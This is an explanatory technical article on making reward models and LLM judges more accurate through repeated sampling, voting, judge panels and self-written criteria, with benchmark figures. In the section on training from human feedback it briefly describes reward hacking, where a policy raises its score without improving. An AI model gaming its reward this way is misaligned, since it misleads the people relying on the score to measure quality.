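# Using extra test-time computation to make reward models more accurate

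## How a reward model works and where extra computation can go

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers in place of a human rater. Training a chatbot requires scoring every answer in each batch before continuing, and there are far too many answers for people to score. For most of the technique's history, reward models produced each score in a single pass through a neural network. Since 2024, researchers have had them write out reasons first, judge the same answers several times, or compare each answer with many others. These methods use extra test-time computation, which is computation done when a model is used rather than when it is trained. Researchers hope that the resulting scores will match human preferences more closely and that language models trained on them will be better.

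### Training from human feedback

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Usually, the language model writes two responses to the same prompt and a human annotator marks the better one, a setup that *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes formally. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

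What the policy maximises in that last step is the score minus a penalty:

average of [ r(x, y) − β × (distance from the starting model) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward model's score. The penalty grows as the policy's behaviour drifts from that of the model it started as, and the constant β sets how strongly drift is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the score only approximates what people want. A policy optimized too heavily for the score can score higher without getting any better, a failure called reward hacking.

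Several algorithms can do the adjusting. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which recurs in work on judges, rewards each sampled output relative to others for the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes four responses and they score 2, 4, 4 and 6. The average is 4, so the update makes the last response more likely and the first less likely, and the middle two don't contribute. Older methods used another large network to estimate the expected score, but GRPO uses the group's average instead. Researchers also train judges with GRPO. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave their judge a reward of 1 when it scored the labelled best response highest, and −1 otherwise.

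A reward model can also improve a language model's answers without further training of the language model. In best-of-N, the language model generates N responses and the user gets the one that the reward model ranks highest. Best-of-N takes much less computation than a training loop, so researchers often use it as a first check on whether a more accurate reward model leads to better answers.

### From comparisons to scores

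Annotators supply comparisons, but the policy needs scores. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that assumes every response has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same chance because the formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a reward model's score has no natural zero.

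Training applies the formula to many labelled pairs and adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Compared with giving A and B equal scores, a confident mistake raises the loss more than an equally confident correct prediction lowers it.

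### Scalar models, critiques and judges

A scalar reward model outputs one number per response in a single pass, with no written reasoning. To build one, developers take a language model and replace its next-word predictor with a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a score. Any weighing of accuracy against tone or completeness must happen in that one pass. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists the drawbacks: the score comes without an explanation, the model performs poorly on data unlike its training set, and the underlying language model's ability to write goes unused.

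Some reward models keep the word-predicting part and use it to write a critique of the response, then compute a number from the prompt, response and critique together. A generative reward model, or judge, drops the score layer. It writes text, and a program extracts the verdict from it. The verdict may be a mark, such as 3 out of 5, or a statement that one response is better than another. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) illustrates both forms.

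A judge's reasoning trace is the text it writes before its verdict. An answer-only judge, such as the one in *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), gives its verdict without writing a trace. The GRAM judge receives two responses in its prompt and answers with the letter A or B, and the probability it assigns to each letter measures the strength of its preference.

Judges can also be pointwise, scoring each response separately, or pairwise, choosing the better of two responses. Scalar models are pointwise, although they learn from pairs. Pairwise judging is closer to the form of the human data and can represent preferences that a single scale cannot, such as a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Its practical weakness is that the training algorithm needs a number for each response, and a pairwise judge cannot score a response on its own.

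Mahan and colleagues get around this by inverting the Bradley-Terry formula. The judge compares the response with a fixed reference response. If it prefers the response with probability p, the reward relative to the reference is log(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 73% gives a reward of 1.0, which matches the gap in the example above. The probability can come from the judge's token probabilities or from counting votes. For example, 24 votes out of 32 give a probability of 75% and a reward of about 1.1. Wang and colleagues use the probability itself as the score and average it over both orders of presentation, because judges tend to favour a response for its position in the prompt.

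### Why repetition helps a judge and not a scalar model

A scalar reward model gives the same response the same score every time, because nothing in its computation is random. If the score is 1.3, the average of 32 runs is also 1.3, with the same error. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason scalar models in most cases cannot gain from repeated sampling. Developers could average the scores of several scalar models instead, but they would have to train the additional models.

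A judge generates its text by sampling. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws a word other than the most probable one. Two runs on the same pair of responses may therefore identify different flaws and reach different verdicts. Combining runs cancels some of the mistakes that vary between them, but it doesn't remove mistakes that every run makes.

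A judge loses this advantage at temperature zero because it always picks the most probable word. It then repeats itself much as a scalar model does, which removes the variation that voting needs. Lambert notes that temperature zero is a common setting for judges because it reduces the variance of their ratings.

### Where the computation can go

The most direct way to use more computation is to draw more judgements. Voting with k samples means drawing k judgements of the same responses and combining them, by majority if they are pairwise or by adding scores if they are pointwise. Adding scores also makes the scale finer. A single score from 1 to 10 leaves many responses tied, but the sum of eight such scores ranges from 8 to 80 and can break ties.

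The judge can also write more before each verdict, as Reward Reasoning Models do. It might rework a calculation line by line before deciding whether the answer is right. Each word or word fragment it writes takes a separate pass through the network, so a thousand-word trace takes at least a thousand passes, compared with one for a scalar model.

A judge can also begin its written evaluation with criteria for the specific request, since a poem and a database query call for different standards. DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu and colleagues trained, writes such criteria first and then assesses the responses against them.

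Pairwise judging also requires choosing how many comparisons to make. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, which means 240 comparisons if the judge sees every pair in both orders. A response's rank depends less on any one verdict as the response takes part in more comparisons.

A developer who can afford the computation can do all of this at once. Sampling eight traces of a thousand words each for every one of those 120 pairs would produce almost a million words of judging for one prompt. A scalar model would score the same sixteen responses in sixteen passes.

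### What the tests measure

Researchers usually report a reward model's static accuracy, which is how often it agrees with the labels on a fixed test set, outside any training run. When each test item is a pair of responses, random guessing is right about half the time. The accuracy means little unless you know where the labels came from, and the common test sets differ considerably in the source of their labels.

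*RewardBench* (2024) consists of prompts with one chosen and one rejected response each, across chat, reasoning and safety. According to *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), its labels are based on judgements by people or by strong models such as GPT-4. *RM-Bench* (2024) covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, and tests whether a reward model notices small errors and avoids being swayed by style. Strong language models wrote both the chosen and rejected responses, and the benchmark also includes variants in other styles. For the safety questions, the label follows from how the response was generated. An uncensored model wrote the harmful answers, and a model with over-cautious instructions wrote the needless refusals.

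Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts, which *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a set of human preferences and a set of answers whose correctness can be verified. JudgeBench pairs a correct response with an incorrect one on hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so its labels reflect correctness rather than preference. PandaLM Test contains pairs of responses to everyday instructions, labeled by human annotators.

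The choice of test can reverse a ranking of reward models. In results that Liu and colleagues collected for DeepSeek-GRM, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.1% on RewardBench, while GPT-4o acting as a judge scored 86.7%. On the human-preference part of PPE, which measures agreement with people's choices, Skywork's model scored 56.6% and GPT-4o scored 67.1%.

### The first attempts, in 2024

Researchers were already using language models as judges in 2023. Mahan and colleagues recount an early finding that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as experts agree with one another. But prompted judges tended to score lower than trained scalar models on preference tests. In 2024, three lines of work tried to get the benefits of both by training reward models that also write text. Their results and the language models they used are long out of date,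 but later methods grew out of this work.

In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) built the hybrid that writes a critique and then outputs a number. They first trained a language model to imitate critiques by a much larger one, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. They then had the trained model write its own critiques and trained the score layer on those. Training the score layer on the larger model's critiques instead lowered average accuracy by 5.60 percentage points for the model with 8 billion parameters and by 3.03 points for the one with 70 billion. On the 2,985 examples of RewardBench, the finished models were 4.65 and 5.84 points more accurate than scalar models of the same sizes.

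In best-of-16, the advantage shrank to 1.84 and 0.89 points of win rate. Even these figures may be unreliable, because Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct both decided the wins and supplied the preference labels for training, with no human raters in either step.

Generative verifiers came from work on mathematics. According to a survey by Liu and colleagues, the model writes a step-by-step check of a solution and then answers a question such as whether the solution is correct. The probability it gives to the word "Yes" is the score. The model can therefore give a graded score, as a scalar model does, without a separate score layer, and it can write several checks of the same solution.

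Mahan and colleagues tested pairwise judges built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 response pairs labeled by GPT-4. Before any training, the model matched 52.25% of held-out labels when it answered at once, and 67.75% when it reasoned first and took a majority vote of 32 samples. Training removed most of this gap, and the scalar model, the answer-only judge and the best reasoning judge all finished at around 73 to 74%. Training the reasoning judge to imitate only those of its own traces that had led to correct verdicts left it at 67.4%, no better than before, while training it on the contrast between successful and failed traces brought it to 73.9%. On data unlike the training set, however, the trained judges beat scalar models by a reported 10% to 45%.

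Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2025. Their scalar model did better on familiar data, while their generative model did better on RewardBench, which neither had trained on. The generative model gave its answer without writing out any reasoning, so reasoning cannot explain the result. The generative form itself seems to generalize better to new data. This may be part of why summaries of the field disagree. Lambert writes that judges tend to score lower than existing reward models on the standard tests. Liu and colleagues, whose survey concentrates on reasoning tasks, conclude that generative models generally do better, probably because they write out their reasoning. Both could be right about the tests they have in mind.

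The 2024 evidence on repetition was limited. The jump that Mahan and colleagues measured before training came from reasoning and voting together, so the effect of voting alone can't be separated out. Ankner and colleagues isolated the effect of repetition by averaging the scores from up to sixteen critiques of each response. Writing one critique had added about five points. Averaging more helped only on RewardBench's reasoning questions, by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger, and did not improve best-of-N selection. Within the reasoning questions, the gain was steady only for responses of one or two sentences. On longer responses, accuracy fell once the number of critiques passed eight.

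## Sampling several judgements and combining them

Later judges have often gained more from repeated sampling than Ankner and colleagues' judges did, but the gains vary widely. The gain depends partly on how the developer draws and combines the samples, but mostly on whether the judge's mistakes change from one sample to the next.

### The procedure

A developer sends the same prompt and responses to the judge k times, shuffling the order of the responses between calls. Judges tend to favour responses in certain positions, and shuffling makes this bias favour different responses in different samples, so much of it cancels when the judgements are combined. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that swapping the two responses changed 32% of verdicts for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and 14.7% for the stronger MiniMax-M2.7.

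The temperature must be above zero, but a high temperature may make each judgement worse. In *VideoRewardBench* (2025), a test of judges on questions about videos, voting at temperature 1.0 never did as well as a single verdict at temperature zero for one judge, LLaVA-Critic-72B. Nine votes at temperature 0.5 did better than the single verdict. Sampling doesn't always hurt. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), switching it off lowered agreement with human judgements, and the majority of three runs was more accurate than a typical single run.

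A program then reads the verdict from each reasoning trace, usually by looking for a fixed marker such as "A". It also needs a rule for traces without a readable verdict. Defaulting to A would add position bias, so Kohli (2026) assigned unreadable verdicts at random in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

The last step is to combine the verdicts. Pairwise verdicts are usually combined by majority vote, with an odd k to prevent ties. *OS-Themis* (2026), which concerns rewards for agents that operate graphical interfaces, compared majority voting across models with rules that required approval from all models or from any one. Majority voting was the most robust, but the share of real successes it recognised oscillated at even numbers of votes.

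### Votes, sums and probabilities

With pointwise scores, the developer can instead add up the samples, which can break ties. Suppose a judge gives each of two responses either a 7 or an 8. The better response gets an 8 in 45% of samples and the worse one in 20%. At temperature zero, both always get a 7 and tie. If the developer samples one score for each, the better response scores higher 36% of the time, lower 11% of the time and the same 53% of the time. If the developer adds up eight scores for each, the better response is ahead 80% of the time, behind 8% and tied 12%.

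*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained pointwise and pairwise judges on the same data, so its results can be used to compare adding scores with voting. It averaged the scores, which ranks responses in the same order as adding them. On the human-preference part of PPE, the pointwise judge with 70 billion parameters agreed with people on 50.6% of pairs when it scored each response once at temperature zero, and on 65.1% after averaging 32 scores. The pairwise judge of the same size went from 66.3% to 67.0% with 32 votes. Averaging improved agreement far more than voting did, mainly because the pointwise judge started so far behind.

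Ties explain much of that gap. On the part of PPE with checkable answers, the pointwise judge gave both responses the same score in 13.7% of pairs, and those pairs did not count as correct. Breaking these ties at random would have raised its accuracy from 65.0% to about 72%. Averaging 32 scores raised it to 74.8%, so random tie-breaking alone would have produced roughly two thirds of the improvement.

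Voting also discards the size of the gap between scores, which summing keeps. If a judge scores two responses 9 and 3 in one sample and 6 and 7 in the next, the vote is tied, but the sum favours the first response by 15 to 10. *VideoRewardBench* includes MM-RLHF-Reward, a model that writes a critique and then computes a score. Summing its scores over seven samples raised its accuracy from 54.5% to 56.5%, while majority voting brought no gain.

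The judge's probabilities can supply the average without repeated sampling. Before it writes a score, the judge assigns a probability to every score it could write. Weighting each score by its probability gives 7.45 and 7.20 in the example above, the values that the average of sampled scores would approach as more were drawn. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared this average with the single most probable score, using GPT-4o and three smaller models, all from 2024. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. On pairs where human raters agreed unanimously, it raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.2% for GPT-4o and from 71.9% to 81.5% for Llama-3.1-8B when the models scored each response without reasoning first. On RewardBench, using the most probable score produced ties on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama,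 and the average picked the right response in about 70% of those.

This shortcut suits answer-only judges better than reasoning ones. Once a judge has written out its reasoning, it usually puts most of the probability on one score. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before scoring, the spread of its pointwise scores on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The remaining probabilities only reflect uncertainty given that one trace. Estimating how often a different trace would lead to a different score requires sampling more traces.

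### When voting helps

Let q be the probability that one sampled verdict on a particular item is right, and suppose that the samples for that item are independent. A majority of three is right if all three verdicts are right or exactly two are:

P(majority of 3 is right) = q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

Subtracting q gives the gain over a single verdict, which simplifies to

gain = q(1 − q)(2q − 1)

The gain is positive when q is above one half and negative when q is below it. The gain is largest at q ≈ 0.79, where three votes add 9.6 percentage points, and falls to zero as q approaches 1 because there are few errors left to remove.

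If every item had q = 0.7, three votes would be right 78.4% of the time and five votes 83.7%, and enough votes would bring accuracy as close to 100% as desired. But items differ in difficulty. Suppose that on 60% of items the judge is right 90% of the time, and on the other 40% it is right only 40% of the time. A single vote is still right 70% of the time, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, but adding votes no longer brings accuracy close to 100%.

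| Votes | Every item at 70% | Easier items (90%) | Harder items (40%) | 60/40 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 90.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 97.2% | 35.2% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 99.1% | 31.7% | 72.2% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 99.9% | 26.7% | 70.6% |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

In the mixture, the first few votes help because accuracy rises more on the easier items than it falls on the harder ones. After that, accuracy on the easier items levels off near its maximum, while accuracy on the harder ones keeps falling. With eleven votes, the judge is less accurate than with one. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of items that the judge gets right more often than not, which is 60% here.

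Voting therefore removes random errors but makes systematic ones more consistent, because it returns the verdict that the judge reaches most often. A single test accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes, since both judges in the table start at 70%. A developer can find out by running the judge several times on each of some labelled items and counting how many it usually gets wrong.

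Researchers have found the same problem when language models vote on answers to questions instead of judging responses. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that majority voting hurts small models on most hard science problems. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites an argument that such voting has a ceiling, which varying the prompt does not raise because the errors stay just as correlated.

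### Measured gains from repeating one judge

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports results for plain majority voting with RRMs, which are pairwise judges that reason at length before each verdict. The table lists these results alongside those of the pairwise J1 judges. The labels in PandaLM Test come from people, as do PPE's preferences.

| Judge | Test | Votes | One verdict | After voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
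| RRM-7B | RewardBench | 16 | 82.2% | 84.8% |
| RRM-32B | RewardBench | 16 | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| RRM-7B | PandaLM Test | 16 | 72.9% | 75.9% |
| RRM-32B | PandaLM Test | 16 | 78.8% | 80.2% |
| J1-Llama-8B | PPE, human preferences | 32 | 60.3% | 60.6% |
| J1-Llama-70B | PPE, human preferences | 32 | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| J1-Llama-8B | PPE, checkable answers | 32 | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| J1-Llama-70B | PPE, checkable answers | 32 | 72.9% | 73.7% |

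All the gains are positive, but none is larger than three points. The larger model of each pair gains less, except on PPE's human preferences, where both gains are under a point. If RRM-7B's errors on RewardBench had been independent and spread evenly over the items, sixteen votes would have raised its accuracy from 82.2% to more than 99%. Its actual gain came mostly from ordinary chat, where accuracy rose from 87.7% to 92.1%, and reasoning, where it rose from 90.0% to 93.8%. On safety questions, accuracy rose only from 80.7% to 81.3%, which suggests that the model mostly repeats the same mistakes there. Sixteen votes from the 7-billion-parameter model were also much less accurate than one verdict from the 32-billion-parameter model.

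Results for judges of images and video vary more. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested models that are now long out of date on pairs with human-checked labels. Using seven votes raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 60.3% to 62.7%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy stayed roughly constant, while using five votes lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B's by 2.6 points. *VideoRewardBench* attributes the failures mainly to the sampling settings, since Li and colleagues used a temperature of only 0.2.

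A low temperature would explain why voting changed little, but not so well why accuracy fell. The way Li and colleagues built the test may be part of the reason. For about three quarters of its items, they kept only pairs that four small models had all misjudged, each by a majority of three votes. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 39.5% on the finished test, below the 50% expected from guessing. A judge that scores this low is probably wrong more than half the time on many items, and voting lowers its accuracy on those.

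Voting has mostly helped in newer multimodal studies, which sample at higher temperatures. On *VideoRewardBench*, whose labels come from annotators and known answers, going from one vote to nine at temperature 1.0 added 10.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 14.3 for R1-Reward, a judge trained by reinforcement learning. It added 5.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 0.9 for the 72-billion-parameter version. These gains may overstate the benefit of voting, because the baseline is a single sample at temperature 1.0, which can be less accurate than a verdict at temperature zero. *MR. Judge* (2025) and *VLRMBench* (2025) also report gains from voting at temperature 0.9. In *VLRMBench*, a model with 3 billion parameters gained 12.4%.

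*R1-Reward* (2025) describes majority voting as improving accuracy gradually, with diminishing returns. It also reports that at least one of fifteen samples is correct almost 100% of the time, and treats this as a sign of untapped potential. But when the judge chooses between two responses, fifteen random guesses would include at least one correct answer 99.997% of the time. The paper's near-100% result shows that the judge's verdicts vary, but it is little evidence that anyone could pick out the correct ones.

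### How correlated repeated judgements are

Statisticians describe the overlap between judges' errors with a correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0 the errors are independent. At ρ = 1 every vote on an item is right or every vote is wrong, and voting changes nothing. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

However many votes the developer adds, they are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent votes, where ρ is the correlation between votes. The 60/40 mixture in the worked example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29, so even unlimited votes would be equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

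Yang and colleagues measured the correlation ρ between repeated samples of a single judge at temperature 0.7. On LLMBar, an adversarial test of 419 response pairs, ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for MiniMax models. By the formula, five samples at a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes. Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

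They also tested whether the correlation can predict a vote's accuracy. Their model assumes that the judge's chance of being right varies between items according to a beta distribution. The judge's average accuracy sets the distribution's mean, and the correlation sets its spread. For a judge that is right 70% of the time with a correlation of 0.7, the model predicts 70.6% accuracy from five votes, whereas assuming independent votes gives 83.7%. On LLMBar, the model's median error was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 when assuming independence. A developer can therefore use a small labelled sample to estimate whether more votes are worth the computation.

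### Panels of different judges

Judges that use different models share fewer errors than repeated samples of the same model, but they still share many. Kohli compared the verdicts of nine judges from seven model families with the majority label of 100 human annotators. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be equivalent to about 5.8 independent votes on the same items.

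The panel was also no better than its best member. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, its majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time. A majority vote gives weaker judges the same weight as the strongest one, and their votes add little new information. Asking the judges to reason step by step on the sentence task raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

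More capable models don't solve the problem of correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. The three averaged 92% accuracy, and their majority vote reached 93.3%. Their error correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preferences about safety, the same three averaged 71%, but their majority vote reached only 68%.

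Wrong labels may account for some of the overlap in the judges' errors. When a pair is mislabelled, every judge that gets it right is counted as making the same error, and this matters most for judges that make few real errors. Kohli notes that some of the labels in the second version of RewardBench come from language models. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random barely changed the correlation, but they report this check for the open models, which make so many real errors that the effect would be hard to see.

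Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent. Adding the five open models to six frontier models raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, and majority-vote accuracy on RewardBench from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT, Claude and Grok alone were worth only 1.4 effective votes but reached 93.3%, because independence helps only if the judges are also accurate.

Correlated votes can also mislead researchers who use a panel to compare two systems. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs and tested whether ten judges significantly preferred one side. The result was significant in 79% of the sets when they treated all 1,000 votes as separate observations, but in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation, as the correlation requires.

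More elaborate ways of combining judges have helped only modestly. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating their error rates from their disagreements. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would achieve. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) pooled the probabilities that six small judges gave to each possible score, using a trained model to set the judges' weights for each item. Its rank correlation with human scores was 0.383, compared with 0.304 for equal weights and 0.341 for the best single judge in each setting. The lead over the best judge was not statistically significant in the ten original settings, but it was with six more settings added.

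A panel of similarly good judges has even less to gain. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested every jury of three drawn from the five best of 16 small judges. Each judge was given the reference answer, and a program determined whether its verdict was correct. The juries added 0.06 points, half the standard error of the measurement, to an accuracy of about 89%.

These comparisons favour the single judge in one respect, because the researchers needed labelled data to identify the best judge. A developer without labels may choose a poor judge, and a panel offers some protection against that. The five open models in Hossain and colleagues' test averaged 66% accuracy on RewardBench individually, and their majority vote reached 70.5%.

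## Writing criteria for each question and discarding weak judgements

Combining repeated judgements can correct errors only if the judgements differ. Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, built that variation into DeepSeek-GRM, a judge they described in April 2025. It writes new criteria for every judgement, and a second model removes the judgements that look unreliable before the rest are combined by voting. Many later reward models also write criteria for each question. This has generally made judges more accurate, but extra computation seems to help more when it is used to apply the criteria than to write more of them.

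### How DeepSeek-GRM scores responses

The judge receives the user's request, all the responses and four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. It first adds criteria that suit the request and gives each one a weight. Liu and colleagues call these criteria "principles". The judge then critiques the responses against them and gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

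One of Liu and colleagues' examples is a request for a JavaScript function that lists the terms of a number sequence. One response is correct, and the other adds an extra term to the formula. In the first of three sampled judgements, DeepSeek-GRM wrongly found a mistake in both responses and gave each an 8. In the other two, it used partly different criteria, including readability and efficiency, and found the real error. It gave the correct response 9 and 10, and the faulty one 5 and 7. Across all three judgements, the correct response scored 27 points and the faulty one 20.

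### Training the judge to write its own criteria

Liu and colleagues first checked whether existing models benefit from writing their own principles. They used Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench with difficult chat questions, and IFEval, a part of PPE in which a program can check whether a response obeyed instructions such as a word limit. GPT-4o's results barely changed when it wrote principles, from 76.1% to 75.9% on Chat Hard and from 56.0% to 55.6% on IFEval. The researchers then kept only the principles that had led GPT-4o to scores matching the labels. With these principles, it reached 77.8% on Chat Hard and 57.5% on IFEval.

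The filter used the correct answers to the same test questions, so this result shows that good principles help, but not that a judge can find them on its own. In a more convincing later test, GPT-4o scored 78.1% and 58.3% with principles written by the finished DeepSeek-GRM, slightly higher than with the filtered principles.

The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has two stages. In the first, an older DeepSeek model judged each training item three times. Liu and colleagues discarded judgements that disagreed with the label and items the model got right all three times, which they considered too easy. The model rarely judged some items correctly, so they also sampled judgements with the correct answer in the prompt. In some of these, the model took a shortcut to the known answer instead of analysing the responses. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B, an open model with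 27 billion parameters, on the 186,000 remaining judgements and about a million examples of general instructions.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. A judgement gets a reward of 1 if it ranks the labelled best response first and −1 otherwise, including for a tie. The judge writes four judgements of the same responses, and GRPO calculates a weight for each by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If only one judgement is right, its weight is 1.73 and each wrong one's is −0.58. The update then makes the whole text of the correct judgement more likely, including its principles. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the weights are zero and the judge learns nothing from that item.

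This reward doesn't directly score the principles or the critique, so they improve only to the extent that better ones lead to correct rankings. Liu and colleagues also needed a fairly strong penalty for drifting from the starting model, because with a weaker one the judge became biased towards some kinds of question and did badly on others.

### Filtering judgements before the vote

The second model, which Liu and colleagues call a meta reward model, is a scalar model built on the same Gemma base. It reads the request, the responses and one sampled judgement, and its score estimates whether that judgement ranked the best response first. They trained it on judgements they had marked right or wrong using the preference labels. By default, only the higher-scoring half of the judgements count towards the vote.

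In the JavaScript example, the meta reward model scored the mistaken first judgement −15.8 and the other two 1.3 and 1.7. Dropping the first judgement would change the totals from 27–20 to 19–12, keeping the correct response 7 points ahead.

The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB, a set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The average therefore combines agreement with people's choices and with checkable answers. All the models use Gemma-2-27B and, as far as their formats allow, the same training data.

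| Method | One sample, temperature 0.5 | One judgement, temperature 0 | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | 67.9% | 69.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM with filter | – | – | 72.0% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, first training stage only | 67.8% | 68.8% | 69.3% | – |
| Pairwise judge | 67.0% | 67.8% | 67.6% | – |
| Written critique, then a number | 68.5% | 68.7% | 68.8% | – |

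Liu and colleagues emphasize that plain voting with 32 samples gained 3.1 points over one sample. But a developer limited to one judgement would set the temperature to zero and get 69.9%, and voting with 32 samples gained only 1.1 points over that. The filter raised that gain to 2.9 points.

The other methods also look worse when compared with their own results at temperature zero. With eight votes, the pairwise judge scored 0.6 points higher than with one sample but 0.2 points lower than at temperature zero. Weighting its votes by token probabilities brought it to 68.1%. The hybrid that writes a critique and then outputs a number gained 0.1 points over temperature zero, because its numbers hardly changed even when its critiques did. DeepSeek-GRM gained 0.7 points from eight samples, the most of any method without a filter.

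The filter helped even when it kept very few judgements. Keeping only the highest-scoring judgement out of 32 gave 71.5%, better than voting over all 32. Keeping eight gave 72.7%, almost the same as keeping sixteen.

On PPE's checkable answers, the filter raised accuracy from 60.4% to 63.2%. About two thirds of that gain came from IFEval, where accuracy rose from 61.0% to 70.4%. On code, accuracy rose only from 49.9% to 50.8%, which is close to chance. A plain scalar model trained on the same preferences scored 66.7% on the checkable answers in one pass, including 68.8% on code. The meta reward model is also a scalar model and takes the responses as input along with the judgement, so some of its benefit may come from assessing the responses directly rather than from recognising poor critiques.

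### What the criteria contributed

Liu and colleagues also trained a version that writes no principles. At temperature zero it scored 67.5%, compared with 69.9% for the full model, and with eight votes it scored 68.0%, compared with 70.6%. The principles therefore added about two and a half points in both settings. They had much less effect on the gain from voting, which was 0.7 points with principles and 0.5 without. The principles seem mainly to have improved individual judgements, whereas Liu and colleagues had suggested that voting works because many different principles together cover more ways of looking at a response.

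Reinforcement learning added 1.1 points to the result of the first training stage. Leaving out the general instruction examples caused the largest loss in these experiments, lowering accuracy after the first stage from 68.8% to 63.3%. Leaving out preferences based on maths problems also reduced accuracy outside maths, from 78.3% to 70.4% on Chat Hard.

Liu and colleagues then compared repeated sampling with using a larger model. On RewardBench, DeepSeek-GRM scored 86.0% with one judgement at temperature zero, 88.5% with 32 votes, and 90.4% with 32 samples and the filter. A version built on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 88.4% with one judgement. They conclude that repeated sampling can improve performance more than using a larger model.

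The comparison isn't even, however. The larger versions skipped reinforcement learning and trained on only 50,000 filtered judgements. Running a model with 27 billion parameters 32 times per score also takes more computation than running one with 671 billion parameters once, although the smaller model needs less memory. The difference in computation is larger still because DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its parameters for each word.

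### Rubric-writing reward models

Later papers usually call a list of criteria a rubric, and they often train one model to write it and another to apply it. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) created training rubrics by showing a language model a preferred and a rejected response and asking what separated them. The rubrics contain hard rules, which the request states explicitly, and principles, which describe more general qualities. The researchers kept a rubric only if a model using it reproduced the known preference. They then trained one model to write such rubrics from the request alone and another, the pairwise judge Rubric-RM, to apply them.

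Without this training, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.7% on ten tests when it wrote and applied its own rubrics. Rubric-RM, built on the same model, averaged 70.1%, or 73.0% with five votes. Its rubrics depend only on the request, so a developer can write one rubric per request and reuse it for every response.

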